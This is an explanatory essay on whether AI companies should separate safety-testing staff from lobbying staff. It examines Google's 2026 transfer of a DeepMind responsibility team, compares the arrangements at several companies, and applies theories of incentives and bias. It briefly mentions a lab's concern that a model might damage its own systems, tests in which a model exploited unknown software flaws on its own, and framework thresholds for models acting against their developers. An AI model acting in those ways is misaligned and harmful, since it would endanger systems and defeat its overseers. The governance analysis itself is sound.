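# Should an AI Lab's Internal Safety Enforcers Be Separated from Its Policy Lobbying?

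## What do safety enforcers and lobbyists do, and what would separating them mean?

Companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, employ people to find out whether a new model is dangerous and to restrict or delay its release if it is. They also employ people to influence what governments do about AI. At some companies, both groups answer to the same executive. The question of whether they should became a practical one in August 2026. That month, the technology newspaper DIGITIMES reported in *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) that Google was moving an AI responsibility team of roughly 90 people from Google DeepMind, its main AI laboratory, to the division that runs lobbying and public policy.

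Safety enforcement at an AI company means testing models, applying the company's safety rules, investigating breaches, and holding releases or attaching conditions to them. Policy advocacy means influencing laws and officials through lobbying, testimony, responses to government consultations, political spending, and supporting publicity. Many companies house policy advocacy in a division called global affairs, sometimes together with legal staff. Anthropic named its first chief global affairs officer, the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, in August 2026 (Dastin, 2026, *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy as Trump tensions*).

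### From first tests to release

The rules that enforcers apply usually sit in a safety framework, a published document that sets out which model capabilities call for which tests and safeguards. Anthropic issued the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. As the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, explains in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised in that version to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect in July and is looser, so more depends on the people who apply it. In it, the company separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not promise to follow the industry-wide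 recommendations on its own.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is a well-documented case. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, a published account of its abilities and test results, describes early signs during training that it would be unusually capable. In response, Anthropic held a 24-hour review of the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) before employees could use an early version widely. The company had not done this before, and it wanted some assurance that the model would not damage its own systems. Internal use began on 24 February.

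The evaluations included automated tests, red-teaming exercises in which experts probed the model for dangerous abilities, and uplift trials that measured how much better people do at a task with a model's help. To see the most the model could do, the testers used a version without safeguards for much of the work on chemical and biological weapons. Outside groups, including government organisations, also ran their own tests.

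At Anthropic, subject experts write up their findings and colleagues comment on them. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the framework, then makes the final decision about what the results mean. The chief executive shares that decision for the Risk Reports, which are periodic assessments that cover the company's models together.

Anthropic had to rely on judgement to decide whether Mythos Preview crossed its safety thresholds. One threshold concerns models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic found it hard to be confident either way, and applied strong safeguards. It judged that the model fell short of the thresholds for novel weapons and for dramatically speeding up AI research, though it was less confident about AI research than it had been for any earlier model. Many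 of the tests with objective scores had become too easy for Mythos Preview, so the company relied on trends in past performance, which it called noisy, and reports from its own staff, which it called subjective. Because these thresholds leave a good deal of room for judgement, the reporting line of the people who apply them (the chain of managers who set their tasks, pay and promotion) is worth arguing about.

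Enforcers also decide which safeguards to use. For weapons-related requests, Anthropic used classifiers, filters that check exchanges as they happen and block dangerous ones. It also controlled who could get an exemption.

Anthropic withheld the model from general release for a different reason. In tests, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. Anthropic offered it only to a small number of partners for defensive security work. The company noted that its framework did not require this restriction, so the decision was discretionary.

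Anthropic later made a wider release in a different form. According to its product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, it developed its Fable models to offer Mythos-level capability more broadly. Subscribers could use Claude Fable 5, which had extra safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5 went at first to selected partners, according to *Behold Mythos!* by DeepLearning.AI, an education company. Such safeguards have a commercial drawback. In its *System Card* (2026) for the September successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic acknowledged that its filters would still block some harmless requests.

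Safety enforcers also work after release, finding and reporting safeguards that have failed. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes an August 2026 disclosure that Anthropic's bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. The company also downgraded one of its own verdicts from February. A hold on release can also cover more than one model. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up.

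Google's *Progress Report* (2026), published in February, describes much the same sequence: testing, safeguards, a launch review and monitoring after launch. One of Google's adversarial testing teams completed more than 350 exercises in 2025. The forum that approved model releases sat inside Google DeepMind, the unit that builds the models.

### What policy advocacy staff do

Anthropic's Public Policy team drafts the suggestions that the company shares with lawmakers, for instance on regulating investment in AI infrastructure, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. When Anthropic announced in March 2026 that the team would grow and open a Washington office, it listed model safety among the team's subjects, along with export controls, infrastructure and protecting electricity customers from higher bills. A team with that many aims may have to choose which to press hardest with a given official, and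 a safety finding can help one aim while hurting another.

Other advocacy staff work on elections. Anthropic's *Political Programs Lead* (2026), a job advertisement from October, offers up to $345,000 a year for someone to run the company's political giving. This includes corporate contributions where the law allows them, and a political action committee, which passes employees' voluntary contributions to candidates. The postholder would help recommend which candidates to support, brief candidates in both parties, organise local support for AI policy in priority states, and keep the leadership informed about races and committees. The advertisement also covers a programme for the 2028 presidential election, which Forlini (2026) reported the same month in *Anthropic is launching a 'presidential engagement' effort to advise candidates on AI*.

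None of these tasks involves testing a model, but they depend on test results, because a company that tells officials its safeguards work has a stake in whether the tests support that claim.

### Where advice ends and advocacy begins

Safety staff can advise lawmakers without being lobbyists. An evaluator provides evidence when they tell a committee what a model did in a test, how the test worked and how sure the testers are. They become an advocate when they ask the committee to pass a bill or to amend it in line with the company's position. Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) is mostly advice. The company's testers reported that models were approaching, and in some cases exceeding, undergraduate-level skill in cybersecurity and expert-level knowledge in some areas of biology, but had not reached the point at which the testers would see substantially higher risks to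 national security. An official could draw either a strict or a relaxed conclusion from these findings.

Anthropic nonetheless published the findings under the heading "Policy", and it has at times placed this kind of work in its Policy team. An earlier job advertisement, for a researcher to test whether future models could cause significant harm, placed the post in a technical research team inside the Policy team. The researcher's daily tasks could include briefing government. The advertisement also described clear demonstrations of what models can do as a way to identify policies that would promote safety. Someone in that post would choose the test, run it and take the result to officials, while working under a manager whose department has positions on what those officials should do next.

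Anthropic's safety framework mixes the two jobs. For models that could help create novel biological or chemical weapons, the company's planned precautions include drafting policy recommendations for early detection and response and sharing them with policymakers. If the company concludes that AI risk across the industry is high, and justifies going ahead partly because its own models add little to that risk, its Risk Report must describe what it did to encourage appropriate regulation. There is a reasonable argument for making lobbying part of the case for release in this way, since one company cannot contain an industry-wide risk alone, but it means that dividing the staff would not fully separate safety work from advocacy.

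### Conflicts of interest and two kinds of independence

A conflict of interest is a situation that puts someone's judgement at risk, whether or not anyone misbehaves. For example, a judge who owns shares in a company should not hear its case. The judge may be scrupulous, but nobody else can check whether the shares influenced the ruling, and the judge may not know either.

Suppose an evaluator has to decide whether a borderline result crosses a threshold while colleagues are telling a legislature that the company's safeguards suffice. If the evaluator's manager also runs the lobbying, that manager has a reason to want the answer to be no, and also controls the evaluator's next promotion. The evaluator can feel pressure even if the manager never gives an order. The pressure can also run the other way, because a company campaigning for stricter rules may find an alarming result useful.

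Anthropic applies a test of this kind to the outside experts who review its Risk Reports. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and everyone above them in its reporting chain must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and those above them also must not have family, romantic or household ties to anyone at the company. The test concerns circumstances, so a reviewer can fail it without having done anything wrong. No employee could pass it, since employees depend on the company for their pay. But the part that covers the reporting chain carries over to internal enforcers, because an evaluator with no stake in a bill may still work for someone who has one.

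Calling a safety team "independent" can mean that it is independent of the people who build and sell models, who want to launch on time, or of the people who lobby, who want officials to hold a certain view. A reorganisation can increase one kind of independence and reduce the other. In April 2024, Google's *Building for our AI future* announced that the company was moving the Responsible AI teams in its research division into Google DeepMind, so that they would be closer to where the models are built. That made the teams less independent of the builders and had no obvious bearing on lobbying. The 2026 transfer moves safety staff further from the builders and closer to the lobbyists, and Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* lists lost access as well as lost independence among the fears about it.

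Separating testers from the engineers who build a model makes testing harder, because testers need early versions of the model and answers to their questions about it. Separating testers from lobbyists affects testing less, because testers can run an evaluation without knowing how a vote will go. It mainly hurts the lobbyists, who may end up describing models they do not understand.

### Degrees of separation

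Companies can keep the two jobs apart in several ways, which they can combine.

| Degree | What the company does | What still connects the two jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Different people | Nobody both tests models and lobbies | A shared manager sets tasks for both groups |
| Different managers | Each group has its own reporting line | The lines meet higher up, at the latest with the chief executive |
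| Different pay goals | Enforcers' bonuses and promotions do not depend on political results | Employees' shares in the company gain or lose value with its political fortunes |
| Information barrier | A rule limits or records what the two departments tell each other | Executives above the barrier hear from both sides |
| Direct line to the board | Enforcers can reach directors without going through management | Directors are responsible for the company's commercial success as well |
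| Outside body | People whom the company does not employ check its decisions, or make them | The company controls access to its models and may pay for the work |

Structural separation means putting safety enforcement and lobbying under different managers, budgets and pay rules so that neither can direct the other. It includes the second and third rows of the table and adds the budget. A company has not achieved it if it only bars its evaluators from lobbying, or if it gives the two groups separate heads but lets the head of global affairs set the testers' budget.

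In March 2026, Anthropic put two such groups under different managers. Its Frontier Red Team, which stress-tests models to find the limits of their abilities, joined a new research unit under co-founder Jack Clark, while Sarah Heck became head of Public Policy. How much an arrangement like this achieves depends on who both managers ultimately report to and what that person has to deliver.

Strict information barriers forbid contact on certain subjects. Looser ones let a lobbyist ask what a model can do but require a record of the conversation, so that any request to soften a finding is documented. The best-known strict example is the Global Settlement of 2003, which separated stock research from investment banking at large US banks. Advocacy departments already work under rules of this type. The Anthropic job advertisement, for example, requires the postholder to maintain any separations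 that campaign finance, lobbying and ethics law demands.

Anthropic's framework gives staff a partial line to the board. They can anonymously report suspected breaches of the framework to a choice of recipients, including at least one executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint concerns that officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board also receives quarterly updates on such reports. However, the channel is for suspected breaches, and an evaluator whose manager has only asked for gentler wording might struggle to say which provision the manager broke.

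Anthropic requires itself to obtain at least one full external review when a Risk Report covers a model that crosses its capability threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits too much for readers to properly judge its conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees can elect board members, must approve the choice of reviewers. The reviewers can publish their disagreements but have no vote on whether the model is released.

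## How do the leading AI companies arrange the two jobs today?

In 2026, Google moved a team of safety testers into the division that lobbies, while Anthropic separated its Frontier Red Team from its lobbyists by giving the two groups different managers. OpenAI keeps safety staff with its researchers. At Microsoft, one office writes the internal AI rules and works on public policy.

### Google's 2026 transfer

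The Wall Street Journal first reported Google's transfer in late August. Its reporter, Erin Woo, had reviewed the internal email announcing the change, according to *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026) in the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks. The team was due to move in early September as part of a wider effort to integrate DeepMind with the rest of the company.

The roughly 90 people on the team test whether Google's models could help someone make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They also study how people interact with chatbots, including the psychological effects. Either kind of work could produce findings that a lobbyist would rather not explain. For example, if the team found that a chatbot was making some users' mental health worse, legislators considering rules for chatbots would want to know.

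Team members told managers that the move would weaken their independence and make it harder to detect threats. They also expected to see less of what the developers of Gemini, Google's main family of models, were doing. According to Blueprint for Free Speech, they worried that without that access they might not know which research questions to ask. Some asked to transfer to research teams that were staying in DeepMind, but Google refused.

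Much of this concerns distance from the people who build the models. Staff could have made the same complaint if Google had moved them to a separate safety department with no lobbyists. The complaint about independence is more relevant to lobbying, but staff made it before the move took effect, so it was a prediction. Blueprint for Free Speech gives no example of anyone in global affairs asking for a softer finding. The refused transfers are also weak evidence about Google's motives, because a company that moves a whole team has an ordinary reason to keep it together.

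Google denied that the change would affect its safety programmes. It said that many of its teams work on AI safety and responsibility, and that bringing the responsibility teams closer together would strengthen "their ability to inform safety for our models and products". Google thus promised more influence but did not say that the team would gain any authority over releases.

According to *Google Moves AI Responsibility Team Out of DeepMind, Raising Safety Independence Concerns* in Daily News, teams working on model behaviour, privacy and security stayed in DeepMind, and the transferred team kept its access to DeepMind's computing resources. Daily News is an unsigned digest, so these details need better confirmation. If they are right, Google has split its safety enforcement between two divisions. The transferred team could keep running large evaluations, but it would need another way to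 learn what the Gemini developers planned to build next.

DeepMind also changed leaders that August. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Sundar Pichai and Demis Hassabis told staff that Hassabis would move from running DeepMind to being its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over DeepMind, reporting to Pichai, Google's chief executive. Kavukcuoglu oversees Gemini's development, frontier research and the Gemini app, so a responsibility team that stayed in DeepMind would have worked under the executive in charge of getting Gemini to customers. Independence from that executive is probably the best argument for moving the team out, although Google did not make that argument in its statement to the newspaper.

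### How Google decides whether a model is safe to release

The transferred team's testing covers one of the main risks in the company's safety framework. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) defines Critical Capability Levels, which are abilities that could lead to severe harm if a model had no safeguards. They cover the kinds of weapons the team tests for, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and models that speed up AI research or act against their developers' intentions. The April version added a lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels, for significant but less severe risks.

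Before a new frontier model's first outside release, testers run what Google calls early warning evaluations to see how close the model is to one of these levels. Google sets an alert threshold below each critical level. When a model reaches the threshold, staff analyse the risk more closely and draw up a response plan. If the model has reached the critical level, they must assess the risk that remains after safeguards, using a safety case, which is a structured argument that the model is safe enough to deploy. The company then decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

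There is room for judgement at most of these steps:

- If staff conclude that a model which set off an alert is still far from the critical level, they may adjust the alert threshold.
- When they assess the risk of misuse, they may consider what other public models can do. If a rival's model is about as capable and has few safeguards, Google may conclude that releasing its own adds little risk.
- An "appropriate governance function" may let a low-risk release, for example to a small number of trusted testers, go ahead without the full assessment.

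Google acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective and says safeguards should balance safety with innovation. A manager who wanted a lenient result might therefore get one by favouring a generous comparison with a rival's model, or by questioning whether an alert threshold was too cautious, without asking anyone to falsify a test. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, Frontier Risk considered the April version an improvement overall, but called its new governance section thin and criticised its reliance on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

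Google wrote in February that DeepMind's Launch Review forum has made the final decision on releases. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* also describes two internal review bodies as they stood before the transfer. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the vice-president for responsibility, chaired a Responsibility and Safety Council that checked projects against Google's AI Principles and advised the teams running them. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, led a council on extreme risks from future systems.

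If the Launch Review forum still works as it did in February, global affairs now manages people who supply some of the evidence, and DeepMind decides how to act on it. The head of global affairs could not approve a dangerous model alone, but the forum can only weigh the findings it receives, and a tester's manager can affect which tests the team runs and how firmly it words the results.

The company also combines safety and policy at its top level. Senior managers and members of Alphabet's board sit on an AGI Futures Council, which advises on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. The council discusses both technical safety priorities and national and international standards. It makes recommendations but does not approve launches, so combining the subjects there is less worrying than combining them in a testing team's reporting line.

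### Google's earlier reorganisations

Google had already put reviewers and lobbyists in the same division. In 2018, after protests over its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon contract, it set up a Responsible Innovation team, which checked projects against the company's AI Principles. Most teams did not have to consult it, according to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*, but it reviewed more than 500 projects in 2023, including the chatbot Bard.

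In January 2024, the team lost its founder and leader, Jen Gennai, and Google moved about 90% of its members to the trust and safety team, part of global affairs. Google said the work would continue, but employees did not know how the reviews would run. Consulting the team had been optional for most projects, so the restructuring mainly made the future of an advisory service uncertain, rather than removing a check on releases.

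In April 2024, Google moved some responsible AI researchers into DeepMind so that they would be close to the models. It said that it had also recently moved other responsibility teams into trust and safety, where it was investing more in AI testing. If trust and safety was still part of global affairs, Google's lobbying division, then that division already had AI testers more than two years before the 2026 transfer. This would help explain Google's stated reason for the transfer, because the DeepMind team would be joining colleagues who do similar work. It would not explain why being close to the models had become less important.

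Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, has long been responsible for both jobs. GASA's *Kent Walker*, a speaker profile from an anti-scam alliance, lists government affairs, content policy, and legal, risk and compliance matters among his responsibilities. Walker oversaw the creation of Google's AI Principles and then chaired its AI Responsibility Council. He has also led the company's advocacy on competition, copyright and privacy. Evidence Action's *Kent Walker*, an undated biography from a charity, lists both responsible innovation and government affairs in his portfolio.

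So the transferred team has joined a division that also contains lawyers and compliance staff, whose work includes telling colleagues what they may not do. Testers could benefit from working near them. But Walker's advocacy role gives him a reason to care how the testers' findings look to officials, even though he also runs compliance.

DeepMind had a smaller version of the same arrangement. Stanford University's *Tom Lue* describes Lue as DeepMind's vice-president of frontier AI global affairs, in charge of its legal, public policy, and frontier AI safety and governance teams. DeepMind also has its own advocacy staff. Owen Larter was its head of frontier policy and public affairs in June, when he and Frazier discussed in *Scaling Laws* how AI companies form their policies (Frazier and Larter, 2026).

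It is unclear how many of the 90 people who moved had worked under Lue. Any who did already shared a manager with lobbyists, so the transfer mainly moved them further from the Gemini developers. The change in reporting line was probably larger for those who had worked under King. This split affects how much of a turning point the transfer was. Google has combined the two jobs in some form since at least 2024, but the combination now also covers a DeepMind team that tests for weapons risks.

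Outsiders may find it hard to learn how the new arrangement works in practice. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a Washington Post report that DeepMind staff in London object to a non-disparagement agreement, which bars them from criticising the company. Many had signed it as a condition of employment, and dozens joined an internal discussion about it. One said that the clause intimidates people even if Google could not enforce it. The clause would give a tester a reason to keep quiet if someone in global affairs pressured them, though the dispute is not about the transfer.

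### Anthropic

Anthropic used to at least partly combine the two jobs in its Policy team. Since the March 2026 reorganisation, testers in the Frontier Red Team have worked under Jack Clark in the new Anthropic Institute, so they do not report to Sarah Heck, who runs Public Policy.

The change has limits. Clark, who manages the testers, used to lead the company's policy work, so he knows the advocacy side well and may still care about it. Cuéllar then joined as chief global affairs officer, which added a layer to the advocacy side. The separation would be much weaker if Clark and Heck both reported to Cuéllar than if the only boss they shared were the chief executive, Dario Amodei.

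Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, not the Frontier Red Team, makes the final decision on safety thresholds, so the officer's place in the company matters more than the red team's. In October 2024, Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. His appointment put the decision on the research side of the company, away from the lobbyists but close to the people who build the models.

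Amodei has a part in both jobs because he shares the decision on Risk Reports with the officer and speaks for Anthropic to governments. Giving testers and lobbyists different managers would not remove that overlap.

### OpenAI

OpenAI merged its safety work into its research organisation in July 2026. Its lobbyists work in a separate global affairs department. This is close to the reverse of Google's arrangement, since OpenAI's safety testers work alongside the people who build the models and apart from the lobbyists. The testers should find it easier to learn about a new model early, but their organisation's main job is to produce that model.

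Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and recommends what to do. Company leaders then decide, and they can reject the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those leaders. In September 2024, OpenAI said the committee, together with the full board, could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

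That gives directors a power over individual releases that Google's AGI Futures Council lacks. That power protects against pressure from lobbyists and product managers if the committee hears about a problem in time. Part-time directors depend on staff for their information, so it still matters whom those staff report to.

### Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Microsoft has combined the two jobs since before Google had testers from DeepMind in global affairs. Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, which dates from 2019, sets internal rules for AI, reviews sensitive uses of it, and helps shape new laws and standards. The office has been part of the legal and external affairs department, which also handles government relations, under the company's president, Brad Smith.

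Combining the two jobs can be practical, because the people who write a company's rules know which legal requirements would work and can prepare the company for laws that are on the way. But they may also come to favour laws that match the rules they have written. Microsoft's 2025 framework for frontier models gives the final decision on the riskiest releases to executive officers or their delegates, rather than to the office that does both jobs alone.

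Less is clear about Meta and xAI. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares their published safety frameworks with those of ten other companies, including Microsoft. Meta's 2025 framework left release decisions to senior decision-makers who review the researchers' assessments. xAI said the same year that it intended to name a "risk owner" for each main area of risk. These arrangements don't show whether either company's enforcers share a manager with its lobbyists below the chief executive.

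### The arrangements compared

The table leaves out Meta and xAI for that reason. "At the latest" means that the two reporting lines meet either at that person or at someone lower down.

| Company | Who enforces | To whom they report | Who lobbies | First shared manager | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, before September 2026 | Responsibility team and other safety staff in DeepMind | DeepMind executives, including King and Lue | Global affairs; DeepMind's policy staff | Lue for some safety staff; for others, Hassabis or Pichai at the latest | DeepMind's Launch Review forum |
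| Google, since September 2026 | Transferred team in global affairs; other safety teams in DeepMind | Global affairs for the transferred team (direct manager unconfirmed); DeepMind for the others | Global affairs; DeepMind's policy staff | Walker at the latest for the transferred team | Launch Review forum, if unchanged since February |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer; Frontier Red Team runs tests | Clark for the red team; the officer's manager is unconfirmed | Public Policy, under Heck; Cuéllar is chief global affairs officer | Amodei at the latest | Amodei, who paused releases in November; the officer rules on safety thresholds |
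| OpenAI | Safety staff in research; Safety Advisory Group | Research leaders for the safety staff | Global affairs | The chief executive, Sam Altman, at the latest | Company leaders; the board and its safety committee can delay a release |
| Microsoft | Office of Responsible AI | Legal and external affairs department | The same department | Smith at the latest | Executive officers or their delegates |

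## What does theory say about giving one department both jobs?

Economists and psychologists have studied such arrangements for decades, mostly among auditors, salespeople, ministries and courts. Four of their arguments bear on an executive like Google's Kent Walker, who oversees both weapons testers and lobbyists. Three are mathematical models of people who knowingly pursue their own interests, and one is a psychological account of people who think they are being fair. How much weight each deserves depends on facts such as how the company pays its managers and who makes the final decision on a release.

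### When one job is easier to measure

A school that pays teachers by their pupils' test scores will probably get better scores, but it may get less of what the test doesn't measure, such as curiosity and clear writing. In 1989, a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave pupils answers to a state test to improve her rating. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, start from the example of test-based pay for teachers and build a general model of employees with several tasks.

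In their model, an employee divides effort among several tasks, and the employer has only an imperfect measure of how well each one went. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus based on those measures. A bigger bonus for one task makes the employee work harder on it, but it also makes the employee's pay depend more on luck and draws effort away from the other tasks.

Suppose the company can measure one task perfectly, and an extra hour spent on it is worth 10. It cannot measure a second task at all, and an extra hour on that one is worth 8. If the first task were the whole job, the best bonus would be the full 10 an hour. But if each extra hour on the first task takes half an hour from the second, the company loses 4 for every 10 it gains, and the best bonus falls to 6. When the tasks compete hour for hour and the company needs both done, it should pay a flat salary with no bonus.

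Holmstrom and Milgrom then find that an employer dividing many tasks between two employees should assign each task to only one of them. The tasks that are easy to measure should go into one job with strong bonuses, and the rest into another with weaker ones. An employer can also protect a task that is hard to measure by forbidding activities that compete with it. A ban is often easier to enforce than a limit, which is why many offices prohibited personal phone calls instead of limiting them to, say, 2% of the working day.

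The theory fits some business practice. Fast-food franchisees, who owned their restaurants, kept at least 90% of their sales revenue after royalties. Managers of restaurants owned by the same chains typically got no explicit bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that a strong bonus would have led those managers to chase sales and neglect the long-term value of restaurants they didn't own.

In an AI company, the employee in this model is the executive who runs both lobbying and safety enforcement. Some results of lobbying are easy to see, such as whether a bill passes, but a good safety decision often has no visible result because it prevents an accident. If the executive's bonus depends on legislation, safety testing is likely to get less money and attention, even if the executive doesn't want to change any particular test result.

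This argument is weaker than it looks, because lobbying is hard to measure too. A bill can fail for reasons that have nothing to do with the company's lobbyists. If the two jobs are about equally hard to measure, the model gives little reason to separate them, and a flat salary for the executive would remove most of the problem. Some parts of testing can also be counted, such as the number of exercises completed. A manager who rewarded testers for that number might get more exercises but easier ones, whether or not the manager also lobbied.

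### Opposed advocates

In many courts, a prosecutor looks for evidence of guilt and a defence lawyer looks for evidence against it, but neither has the job of finding the truth. Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole argued in 1999 that such a system can gather more information than one neutral investigator. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) describes and extends Dewatripont and Tirole's model.

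A decision-maker can move in one of two directions or stay with the status quo. There may be good evidence for either move, but the decision-maker cannot observe the effort that goes into finding it. The decision is easier to verify than the quality of the evidence, so the investigator's pay has to depend on the decision. But a lone investigator who finds strong evidence on both sides earns the same as one who finds nothing, because the two findings cancel out and the status quo stays.

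Suppose that each search has a 40% chance of finding something, and that the investigator earns a bonus whenever the decision moves away from the status quo. Searching on one side earns the bonus 40% of the time. Searching on both sides earns it 48% of the time, because the decision moves only when exactly one search succeeds. The second search takes as much effort as the first but adds only 8 percentage points. To make it worthwhile, the bonus has to be 12.5 times the cost of a search, so the expected pay for two searches is six times the cost of one.

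The alternative is to hire two advocates and pay each one only when the decision goes their way. If both search, each wins 24% of the time, and a bonus of about 4.2 times the cost of a search is enough to keep them searching. The expected total payment is twice the cost of a search, a third of what the lone investigator required.

Applied to an AI company, this theory favors having one team look for reasons to hold back a model while another argues for release. If a single department did both jobs and its rewards depended on the outcome, it would have little reason to pursue an alarming finding once it had a reassuring one. But product managers are usually the ones who argue for release inside a company. The theory applies to lobbyists only if they have a stake in the release decision, for instance because holding back the model would contradict what they have been telling officials.

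The theory also gives little support for neutral enforcers. In this model they are partisans for caution, and whoever hears both sides is neutral. Relying on partisans has a drawback, though. Che and Kartik (2009) found in *Opinions as Incentives* that an adviser who disagrees more with the decision-maker works harder to gather information but reveals less of it. A safety team of pessimists might therefore test thoroughly but say little about good results. To correct for that, the team arguing for release would need access to the same test results.

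Beniers and colleagues add that the order of the searches matters. If both sides search at once and one finds evidence early, the other may give up because it can no longer win outright. The decision-maker can keep the second side working by also paying for a draw, but then some of the money goes to people who did nothing. Taking turns reduces that waste but slows the decision. When a company already leans towards one option, it also saves effort by having the side that opposes that option search first, because the other side has nothing to rebut until that search finds evidence. A company that releases models by default should therefore let its testers search first. Google's framework roughly follows this order.

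### What a listener can learn from an interested speaker

Testers and lobbyists both report to people who know less than they do. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed speaker who sends a message to a listener with somewhat different goals, who then acts on it. The speaker faces no direct penalty for sending any particular message. The listener cannot check the message but understands the speaker's motives.

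When the speaker is biased, the listener can believe only vague messages. In effect, the speaker tells the listener which of several ranges the truth falls in. If the listener tried to recover the exact truth by subtracting the bias, a speaker who expected that would exaggerate further, the listener would subtract more, and a precise message would soon mean nothing. Messages can be more informative when the two people's interests are closer.

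For example, suppose a model's danger score is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A release forum wants its precautions to match the score, while the manager who reports to it wants precautions 0.1 lower. The manager can credibly convey only whether the score is below or above 0.7. If the manager says "below", the forum sets precautions at 0.35, the middle of that range. If the manager says "above", it sets them at 0.85. When the score is exactly 0.7, the manager wants precautions of 0.6, which is halfway between the forum's two responses, so either message is equally good for the manager. At any lower score, the manager prefers "below".

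Three messages could be credible if the manager's preferred precautions were only 0.05 lower than the forum's, but if they were 0.25 lower, none could be, and the forum would have to ignore the manager. In a corrigendum to the original paper, Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected errors in the proof that messages take this form and confirmed the theorem.

Messages convey nothing when the speaker wants the same action whatever the truth is, according to *Cheap Talk* (2024), a set of lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare. A lobbyist who would ask officials to leave a model alone regardless of its test results is such a speaker. If officials know that a tester answers to the lobbyist's manager, they may discount the tester's reports too, including the accurate ones.

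This result applies to claims that nobody can check. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a separate family of economic models in which speakers can withhold information but cannot lie. Beniers and colleagues discuss one from 1986, by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, in which a sophisticated listener notices what a speaker has left out and draws conclusions from it. A less sophisticated listener learns only what someone chooses to reveal, and so does better with several speakers whose interests conflict.

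In theory, therefore, a shared manager does more harm when a verdict depends on judgement than when an oversight body can inspect the raw test results. Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview depended partly on judgement.

A slanted report can also mislead the organisation that commissioned it. *A Model of PO Management* considers a government that uses an agency's report both to make its own decision and to persuade the public. Such a government might staff the agency with people who tend to favour war, or encourage them to gather evidence selectively. It then relies on the same slanted report it gives the public, and may decide badly. An AI company that uses one set of findings to decide on a launch and to reassure legislators runs the same risk.

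### Bias that people do not notice

In the economic models, a biased person knows the truth and chooses what to do with it. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) argues that this view is too harsh on most professionals. The paper looks at the auditors who check US companies' accounts. Each company hires and pays its own auditor, so the auditor has a reason to avoid a negative opinion. Many auditors also sold consulting services to the same clients.

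Moore and colleagues call what happens to such people "moral seduction". The pressures build gradually, and most professionals do not notice them. Each decision feels justified at the time, and they come to see critics as ignorant or unfair. The explanation draws on psychological research into motivated reasoning, the tendency to weigh evidence in favour of what one wants to be true. If it is right, an auditor's sincere assurance of independence is weak evidence, and so is an AI evaluator's statement that nobody has ever pressured them.

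Experiments support part of this account. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, found that affiliation with an interested party easily influenced people's judgements, even when they had clear incentives to be objective. Their private judgements were consistent with their public statements, which suggests that they believed what they said.

An AI company might keep its testers under the head of global affairs but remove political goals from their bonuses. That would answer much of Holmstrom and Milgrom's concern, but the experiments suggest that affiliation can bias people even when their pay rewards accuracy. Moving the testers to another manager would weaken their tie to the lobbyists, but they would still work for the company, have friends there and perhaps own its shares. None of this research shows how much of an evaluator's bias would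 come from the lobbyists and how much from the company as a whole.

Moore and colleagues also distinguish independence in fact from independence in appearance. In June 2000, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, drafted rules to stop auditors from selling many consulting services to their clients. The large accounting firms lobbied against the rules and sharply increased their political donations, and members of Congress pressed the SEC to back down. Auditors kept the consulting work, and their clients only had to disclose what they paid for it.

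After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which required the partner in charge of a company's audit to rotate every five years but allowed the audit firm to stay. An AI company could make a similarly superficial change by giving testers and lobbyists different managers who both report to an executive with political goals.

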